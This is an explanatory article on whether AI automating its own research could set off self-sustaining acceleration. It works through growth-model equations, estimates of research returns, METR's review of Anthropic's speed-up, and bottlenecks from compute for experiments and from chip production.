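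AI workers also avoid the delay that would have limited human growth. A new person needs about twenty years before they can contribute to research, while a laboratory can start another copy of a trained model as soon as it has a free chip. So the loop could run much faster than Kremer's, if it runs at all. But *γ* is 1 here, compared with 2 in the farming example, so a smaller increase in the difficulty of research would stop growth from accelerating. Extra copies also help only if other inputs, such as computing power for experiments, do not hold the work back.

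The repaired link would still depend on decisions. Parents who could afford more children spent the money on other things, and an AI company can use its extra AI labour to serve customers instead of doing research. If the share that goes into research shrinks as companies get richer, *γ* falls, much as it did for families. Competition may push the other way, since a laboratory that cuts back its research risks falling behind in a way that a family with only two children does not. Governments could also intervene, as von Foerster's group wanted them to with births.

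## How strong is the feedback in AI research today?

A rough calculation from September 2026 puts the feedback in AI research at a little over half the strength needed to sustain acceleration by itself, though some of its inputs are little more than guesses. Two months later, an outside review with unusual access to Anthropic's data found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

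### Estimating the returns to research

Modellers usually estimate the returns to research, *r*, by comparing two growth rates. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, then

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_R},$$

where *g*_A is the growth rate of efficiency and *g*_R that of research effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every nine months and effort every twelve, *r* is about 1.3. The method works less well during an acceleration, when effort runs ahead of the results it will eventually bring and the ratio understates *r*.

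The standard source for older industries is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. That alone doesn't put *r* below 1, since *r* is about 5 for chips.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) made similar estimates for software. The table gives its central values, as reported by Eth and Davidson for Forethought. The last column shows a toy calculation that assumes AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, with no duplicated effort (*λ* = 1).

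| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 times |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 times |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 times |
| Reinforcement learning (savings in data) | 1.6 | 0.77 times |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 0.61 times |

Forethought gives computer vision the most weight, because it is closest to the AI systems that might automate research. Its estimate of *r* for vision ranges from 0.8 (5th percentile) to 2.4 (95th percentile). Each doubling takes 19% longer than the last at 0.8 and a third less time at 2.4, so the data are consistent with either a fading feedback loop or an explosive one. For language models, Forethought could cite only a preliminary internal analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which suggested an *r* at least as high as for vision.

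These estimates also measure something slightly different from what the growth model requires. The vision figure measures savings in training, but the number of AI workers a laboratory can run depends on how much computing power a trained model uses. The figure also measures research effort by counting researchers. If computing power for experiments grew faster than the number of researchers, effort grew faster than the headcount, and *r* is lower than estimated.

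### From better algorithms back to more research

An *r* above 1 is enough for self-sustaining acceleration only if doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. That would happen if AI did all the research, but people still do much of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the loop into three links and require that

$$r \times \varepsilon_R \times \varepsilon_C > 1.$$

The last two terms, *ε*_R and *ε*_C, are elasticities. Research effort rises by *ε*_R percent when AI capability rises by 1%, and capability rises by *ε*_C percent when efficiency rises by 1%.

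The condition follows from the power law. With only part of the research effort coming from AI, the feedback exponent becomes

$$p = 1 - \beta + \lambda\,\varepsilon_R\,\varepsilon_C,$$

and requiring *p* to exceed 1 gives the condition above, since *r* = *λ*/*β*. If the two elasticities multiply to 1, the simpler condition, *r* > 1, returns.

To put numbers into the formula, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. They set *r* to 1 because both efficiency and effort seem to have roughly tripled every year. They take the efficiency figure from a 2024 study of pretraining. They base the effort figure on the growth in staff at leading laboratories (two- to threefold a year) and in AI chips worldwide (about 3.3-fold a year).

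The link from efficiency to capability is assigned a value of 6.5, the slope of a line relating models' ECI scores to the natural logarithm of their training compute. This assumes that doubling an algorithm's efficiency helps as much as doubling the compute. With that slope, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

They have "almost no evidence" for the remaining link, from capability to research effort, so they work out how strong it would have to be. With *r* at 1, the 4.5 points that come with a doubling of efficiency must also double research effort, or raise it by 15% per point (a logarithmic rate, nearer 17% with compounding). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so the company would meet the condition if switching models made its research 15% more productive.

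They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded.

In a toy calculation, these values put the product of the three terms at 0.56. With feedback of that strength, each doubling of efficiency that comes from outside inputs, such as more researchers and chips, eventually leads to about 2.3 doublings in total. But if the outside inputs stop growing, the growth rate falls.

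### The weakest numbers

The 9% figure depends on people's impressions of their own work, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The 9% figure also combines data from two models, since the staff were judging Claude Mythos Preview and the ECI score is for Opus 4.8.

The paper also estimates the same number from spending. It interprets a 2023 study as implying that one more ECI point is worth as much as 15% to 30% more AI workers. Multiplying this figure by the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers gives the effect on total research effort. If the figure is 30%, that share would have to be just over half to meet the condition, and if it is 15%, even spending the whole budget on AI workers would fall slightly short. Laboratories don't publish the share, and Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still small. This estimate suggests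 a weaker feedback loop than the staff survey does, although the 2023 study is out of date.

The value of *r* is also uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table shows the value each estimate would imply, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | Implied *r* | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
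|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| Pretraining, figure used in the calibration | 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| All stages of development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| All stages of development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

On the fastest estimate, the 9% would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort were also growing tenfold a year, *r* would be back at 1.

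The third link, from efficiency to capability, is the best measured of the three, but better algorithms may need more training compute to give their full benefit. Two METR researchers who co-wrote the paper call its calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### Why so much more code brings so little more research

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures on how much work AI does inside a laboratory. Besides Claude's 80% share of merged code, it reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

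Even a large gain in coding can have a small effect on the whole project. If coding takes up a share *s* of the work and becomes *m* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/m}.$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If coding is 40% of the work and becomes ten times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of 1.6. Even if code appeared instantly, the factor would be only 1.7. Anthropic has run into this problem. Its staff now have more code to review and more ideas to pursue than they have time for.

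Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but they didn't bring four years of progress in AI.

Research needs computing power as well as people. A 2024 study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If an input's importance matches its share of spending, making researchers four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60%. Over the same 16 ECI points, that is a gain of 3% per point instead of 9%.

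Anthropic's tests suggest which parts of research AI handles well. One standard task is making the code that trains a small model run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and the AI receives the goal and the test of success in advance.

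Choosing what to do next is harder for models. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, judged that Mythos Preview made a better choice than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025. In 127 moments when the researchers had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

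Claude has also run a whole research project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. Agents running on Claude closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000 in computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

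### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September 2026, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* lists four reasons: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research; each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the one before; faster progress would need exponentially more money and computing; and Naam saw no sign yet that AI progress had accelerated.

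This gap can be reconciled with the seemingly much smaller one that Cunningham and colleagues found, assuming that Naam measures strength in a similar way. With the 3% per point from the salary calculation, the product of the three terms drops from 0.56 to 0.19, so the loop would have to be about five times stronger. Whether the feedback looks nearly strong enough or far too weak may therefore depend largely on how much a more productive researcher adds to the whole laboratory's work.

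In a follow-up post, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam considers whether using more agents could make up for this weakness. In the experiments he examines, agents working in parallel solve many problems faster, but adding more of them soon stops helping with harder problems. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar result from METR, which paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors could keep finding more at about $2,500 for each 1% gain.

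The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. They estimated a model of the loop and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with chips, that leaves open whether *r* is above 1.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Naam's fourth reason, the lack of any visible acceleration, is now the hardest to defend. On 5 November 2026, the research organisation METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff and to data on training, computing and unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure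 could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

Progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's version of the ECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

In a toy calculation based on that guess, the pace of progress rises from 1 to 1.9, and AI contributes about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Without that contribution, the pace would be about 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. By contrast, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff with access to the most capable internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual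 gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also cited its own research on how badly people judge their gains from AI.

The November estimate has weaknesses too. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate real progress, and the years from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The case for acceleration also depends heavily on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of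 Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version was more cautious, describing AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR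 concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

Progress at twice the old pace does not by itself show a self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's outside inputs were growing throughout. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, reports that some sceptics attributed the progress mainly to fast-growing spending on computing. METR's finding about training compute answers only part of this objection, since a laboratory also needs compute to run experiments and AI workers. Other causes are possible. By April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found an acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which are a change in what researchers build and not necessarily in how fast they work.

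### Is the loop getting stronger?

The best reason to think so is that the 9% is an average over more than a year, during which AI became far more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues expect each extra point to have a growing effect, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. As a toy calculation, suppose the first eight of the 16 ECI points raised productivity by only 20%, and the last eight produced the rest of the fourfold gain. The average would still be 9% per point, but each of the later points would have added about 15%, which is the threshold.

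Anthropic's polls suggest the same, though they may not be reliable. The reported gain was about fourfold with Mythos Preview in March, roughly sixfold with the later Mythos 5, and twelvefold with the newest internal model in October. If the rise from sixfold to twelvefold was real and also doubled total research effort, it would meet the condition as long as the newest model scores less than 4.5 ECI points above Mythos 5. If researchers account for only a third of research effort, the gap would have to be less than 1.5 points.

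OpenAI's hundredfold increase in computing for internal coding is better evidence in one respect, because it reflects what a laboratory did rather than what its staff felt. A company that moves scarce computing power from experiments to AI workers presumably expects to gain more from the workers than from the experiments. But the increase may have started from almost nothing, and a company can misjudge what it will gain.

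The acceleration was larger than many specialists had expected. Thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's published estimates rose from at least 1.5 times in late September, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, to 1.7 times in the documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 is higher partly because it includes newer, unreleased models, so these figures do not show a speed-up from one week to the next.

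The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research will soon follow mathematics, where AI went in a few years from failing at simple addition to solving famous problems. He thinks both fields have many easy gains left for a very persistent system. But mathematics has an advantage because a computer can often check a proof easily, while testing a new training method may take a large, expensive experiment.

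METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review. Its researchers heard that AI still contributes mainly as an assistant, though there are some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. Shortly before the review came out, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. In a separate paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July.

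Settling how strong the loop is will take data from laboratories, not more polls. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI workers, and to run randomised trials of how extra capability affects productivity. A laboratory could, for instance, give some teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare how much research each group completes. This would measure the effect of capability on research productivity, for which there is now almost no evidence.

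## Does a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

In the simplest growth model, chips are used only to run AI researchers. But those researchers also have to test their ideas, often by training a model, which takes chips too. Better algorithms don't add chips, and a laboratory's stock hardly grows over a few months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists shortages of computing power for experiments and of training data among the things that may slow software progress.

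Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A laboratory can move chips from AI workers to experiments, but only once. If each starts with half the chips, the move can at most double the number of experiments.

The objection depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set out the view that a laboratory with more labour could design its experiments more carefully, choose the most promising ones and try them on a small scale. They also give the sceptics' reply, that the laboratory eventually has to test its ideas in runs that need a lot of computing power.

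### A thousand times the labour

Economists often describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. In the version that Whitfill and Wu use, research effort *F* depends on the computing power available for experiments, *E*, and on labour, *L*:

$$F = \left[\theta E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\theta)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

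The weight *θ* lies between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If *σ* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing. If it is below 1, they are complements, and each is of little use without the other. If it equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, *E*^*θ* × *L*^(1−*θ*).

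In a toy calculation, let both inputs start at 1 with equal weights, so that effort is also 1. Labour then rises a thousandfold while computing stays fixed. If *σ* is 2, effort becomes

$$F = \left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{1000}\right)^2 \approx 266.$$

If *σ* is 0.5, it becomes

$$F = \frac{1}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac{1}{1000}} \approx 2.$$

The same thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 266 in one case and only doubles it in the other. The table also includes two values in between.

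| *σ* | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With a million times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour is 0.9, the two inputs are complements and research effort has an upper limit, but a million times the labour would still leave effort far below that limit.

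### When the shortage rules out an explosion

Whitfill and Wu put this kind of research effort into Jones's equation and assume that AI labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. If *σ* is above 1, labour eventually outweighs computing, and the usual condition for an explosion applies, that the returns to research, *r*, exceed 1. If *σ* is 1, labour's effect is reduced by its weight, 1 − *θ*, so *r* must exceed 1/(1 − *θ*), which is 2 when labour and computing have equal weights.

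If *σ* is below 1, research effort has an upper limit. Growth can then explode only if ideas become easier to find as the field advances (*β* < 0). Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because it would mean that even a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion.

These conditions describe growth without end, where a *σ* of 0.99 stops the acceleration just as surely as one of 0.5. Over a limited range, the exact value matters a great deal. Suppose AI does all the research, the weights are equal, *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, so that *r* is 5. In this toy case, with *σ* at 0.5, growth accelerates only until efficiency has quadrupled, and the growth rate peaks about 21% above its starting value. With *σ* at 0.9, growth accelerates until efficiency has risen about 260,000-fold, and the growth rate peaks at nearly six times its starting value. Most people would call that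 an intelligence explosion, even though it eventually fades.

A lower *r* makes the shortage much more harmful. If the weights are equal, *σ* is below 1 and *r* is 2 or less, growth slows from the start. Most estimates of *r* for AI software are 2 or less.

### What four laboratories bought

To estimate *σ*, Whitfill and Wu studied what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. A company that tries to keep its costs down uses more of whatever becomes cheaper, and *σ* measures how much more. When the price of computing halves relative to wages, *σ* is 1 if the company doubles its computing per employee and 2 if it quadruples it.

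The estimate uses 27 observations, each for one laboratory in one year. Headcounts came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of computing from the cost of renting chips. The resulting *σ* was 2.58, so labour and computing look like good substitutes.

They then tried a second version of the model, which counts how many near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run instead of measuring its computing power. Laboratories train ever larger models, and an experiment may be informative only if it is nearly as large as the latest ones. This version gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

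A toy example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. Suppose computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using a hundred times as much per employee. This gives a *σ* of 2 when the input is measured in computing. But if the largest training runs have also grown a hundredfold, a full-size experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages, and the laboratory runs the same number per employee as before, so *σ* is 0 when the input is measured in full-size experiments.

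Whitfill and Wu leave open which version is right. The one based on computing uses somewhat better data. But if that version were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed completely.

The version based on experiments has a serious problem of its own. Laboratories don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This is almost the same as assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. The ratio would also be very different if, as estimated, 90% of OpenAI's computing went to experiments. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, their estimate could be badly off.

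Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They would like laboratories to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power. Since that is expensive, they also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper?

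Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, accepts that a fixed stock of chips would slow research. But better algorithms also reduce the computing that experiments need. Between 2012 and 2019, the computing needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell by a factor of 44.

If this continues, the shortage eases as research advances. Suppose the number of useful experiments per chip rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, as the number of AI workers does. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles both inputs, which doubles effort in this production function whatever *σ* is. The condition for an explosion is again that *r* exceeds 1.

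Whitfill and Wu offer a counterargument, though they don't address it to Eth and Davidson. If experiments have to be close to the size of the latest models, better algorithms improve the experiments and the models equally. A laboratory with enough chips for ten full-size runs still has enough for ten after efficiency doubles. Each run produces a better model, but researchers get no more runs to learn from.

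So the reply works if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed standard, but not if every test needs a frontier model. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. A constant advantage like this speeds up research but doesn't change the long-run condition. However, if AI systems kept getting better at predicting large runs from small ones, the number of useful experiments would keep rising.

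As the estimates in the previous section show, pretraining efficiency has risen faster for the largest models than for small ones. Some improvements therefore seem to help only at large scale, where testing takes the most computing power, so small experiments may not be enough to find them. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute *T* multiplied by either *A* or *T*, whichever is smaller. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it further has no effect until the laboratory gets more computing power.

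They also suggest a more hopeful explanation. Laboratories expected their training runs to grow, so they had much more reason to look for algorithms that suit large runs than for others. If their stock of chips were fixed, laboratories would search differently, but nobody knows how much they would find.

### Experiments that have to wait

More chips would not remove every delay, because many computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones (Trammell 2026, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*). Extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't make a single experiment finish sooner.

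Trammell gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would need time to find, carry out and test improvements, probably over several rounds. Standard growth models have no such limit. If *λ* is 0.5, for instance, multiplying the number of researchers by a trillion makes progress a million times as fast.

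Trammell therefore adds to the model the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Software that manages a team of AI agents is one example. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, these tools or research effort. If the tools improve at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than the rest of the technology, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

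AIs doing research have some advantages in working together, since copies can share code and records without years of training. But copies also have the same blind spots, and Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Hardly anyone has studied how quickly the tools for parallel research improve. Trammell suggests giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same problem for a fixed time, then checking at what group size additional agents start to repeat each other's work. METR's NanoGPT experiments don't measure this, because they varied the budget and not the number of agents working at once.

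### Why a partial speed-up gives only a spurt

Bottlenecks can also arise when AI is much better at some kinds of research than others. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, overall efficiency *A* depends on two necessary parts of the training process, and AI helps to improve only one of them. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts and their computing costs add up, then

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}.$$

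Suppose a training run uses 100 units of computing, 10 for the part that AI can't improve and 90 for the part that it can. When the second part becomes ten times as efficient, the whole run uses 19 units. When it becomes a hundred times as efficient, the run uses 10.9. The run can never use less than 10, so overall efficiency can never rise more than tenfold.

There is feedback if AI does all the research on the second part and the number of AI workers grows with overall efficiency. With *λ* at 1 and *β* at 0.2, the growth rate of overall efficiency then rises until efficiency has quadrupled, when the rate is 86% higher than at the start. After that the growth rate falls, and by the time efficiency is 9.2 times its starting level, the rate is a third of what it was at the start.

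The slowdown happens because the improvable part becomes a smaller share of the run. At first it accounts for 90%, so nearly every gain there carries over to the whole. By the end it accounts for only 8%, so even a very large gain saves little. Anyone who measured only the first quadrupling would see self-sustaining acceleration and might expect it to continue.

A spurt can restart if AI learns to improve the part it couldn't improve before. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results take little computing power to check, as when researchers make a finished model run more efficiently. They expect smaller gains in the design of new architectures, where testing an idea takes more computing power. For the same reason, AI systems might progress faster and faster in programming and mathematics while abilities that are harder to test, such as research taste, lag behind.

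### Weak links

Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies the standard model, has recently studied tasks that hold back everything else, in work with Tonetti whose title refers to "weak links". *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarises this work. When some tasks still depend on people, each additional AI worker is less useful than the last. The elasticity of output with respect to AI labour falls, and the growth due to AI trails off. The economists call this "endogenous dampening".

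Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but they show that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Under Amdahl's law, even if AI does its tasks instantly, research speeds up only tenfold when AI does 90% of the work and a hundredfold when it does 99%. Each further doubling of speed requires AI to take over half of the work people still do.

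*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies a model of this kind to AI research. Greater efficiency gives a laboratory more AI labour for tasks that AI can already do, while greater capability lets AI do new tasks. The paper objects to models that treat more workers as a substitute for ability, which imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT model.

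Chips for experiments are a different kind of weak link, because an AI system may eventually learn every task that a researcher does but can't replace the hardware that experiments run on. If thinking can't substitute well enough for experiments, and experiments don't come to need less computing power, a lasting acceleration requires more chips.

### Loops that make more chips

AI could also help to supply more computing power. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, considers one feedback loop through software and two through hardware. The table gives its rough estimates of the probability that each loop, once AI runs it, would be strong enough to keep accelerating without the others.

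| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI laboratories | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years to build a factory | About 80% |

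Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at about 90% for all three loops. These figures leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because, as Christiano told Roth, machines can build more machines, so even a little additional technical progress is enough to speed up growth. Scarce materials could prevent this, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

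AI will probably take over software research first because the work is entirely virtual and AI laboratories can collect the data they need from their own staff. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from experienced researchers to apprentices and many of the experiments are physical. Production comes last because it needs advanced robots.

These differences in timing limit how much the wider loops can help. If a factory takes three years to build, a software loop with three-month rounds completes twelve of them before the factory makes its first chip. A software explosion that lacks chips for experiments would be limited to the existing stock and the output of factories already under construction. But a software loop that is too weak to accelerate alone may start to accelerate once the extra chips arrive.

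Forethought describes three plausible sequences. In the gradual one, software and chip technology are not enough for acceleration, so growth starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as AI expands chip production. In the bumpy one, software efficiency improves quickly by about a thousandfold before progress slows, and the hardware loops later cause a second acceleration. In the rapid one, software improves by a factor of a million or more within months, and the resulting AI is capable enough to shorten hardware delays so that there is no noticeable pause.

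How far AI could shorten those delays is very uncertain. Forethought mentions that fruit flies can double their numbers, and therefore their total brain tissue, in days. This is weak evidence about how quickly chip production could double, because a fruit fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and chip factories are very different from flies.

### Putting several loops into one condition

Two loops that are each too weak to accelerate alone can still accelerate together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for this. Cunningham and colleagues present it by first arranging the strengths of all the links in a matrix. Each entry is the percentage by which one quantity's rate of improvement rises when another quantity, or the same one, is 1% higher.

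For a toy example with only software and chips, take the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row describes software, which improves 0.8% faster if it is 1% better and 0.3% faster if there are 1% more chips. The bottom row describes chips in the same way. Each loop by itself has a feedback exponent *p* of 0.8, so its growth would fade.

If software and chips are both 1% higher, the effects add up:

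$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1.1\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both now improve 1.1% faster although each is only 1% higher, so their growth rates rise. The factor 1.1 is the matrix's dominant, or largest, eigenvalue. An eigenvalue is a number by which a matrix multiplies a particular combination of quantities without changing their proportions. Like *p* in the one-loop model, the dominant eigenvalue makes growth accelerate by itself if it exceeds 1.

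For any two loops that would fade alone, with own exponents *a* and *d* and cross-links *b* and *c*, the condition is

$$bc > (1-a)(1-d).$$

In the example, 0.09 is greater than 0.04. If AI helped less with chips, so that the link fell from 0.3 to 0.1, the left side would be 0.03, the eigenvalue would drop to 0.97, and growth would fade. If AI didn't help with chips at all, the eigenvalue would be 0.8. A large supply of chips would still speed up software, but software gains wouldn't produce more chips.

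An eigenvalue just above 1, like a *p* just above 1, doesn't mean that anything dramatic happens soon. The condition also leaves out delays, so a chip link of 0.3 counts the same whether chips arrive next week or in five years.

Money can link the loops as well. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues derive that growth accelerates if the strengths of the core research loop and the loops through spending add up to more than 1. If the core loop has a strength of 0.56, as their rough figures imply, the loops through spending would have to add more than 0.44. These loops could operate within a single company long before they affect the whole economy. At present, though, much of the money AI laboratories spend comes from investors acting on their expectations, so chip purchases may rise or fall without any change in what AI can do.

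### A singularity within six years

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation that reaches a singularity within six years. It assumes that AI does all software research and 5% of tasks in the rest of the economy, and its other values come from recent trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI speeds up research in several fields at once, and part of the extra output funds more research and computing.

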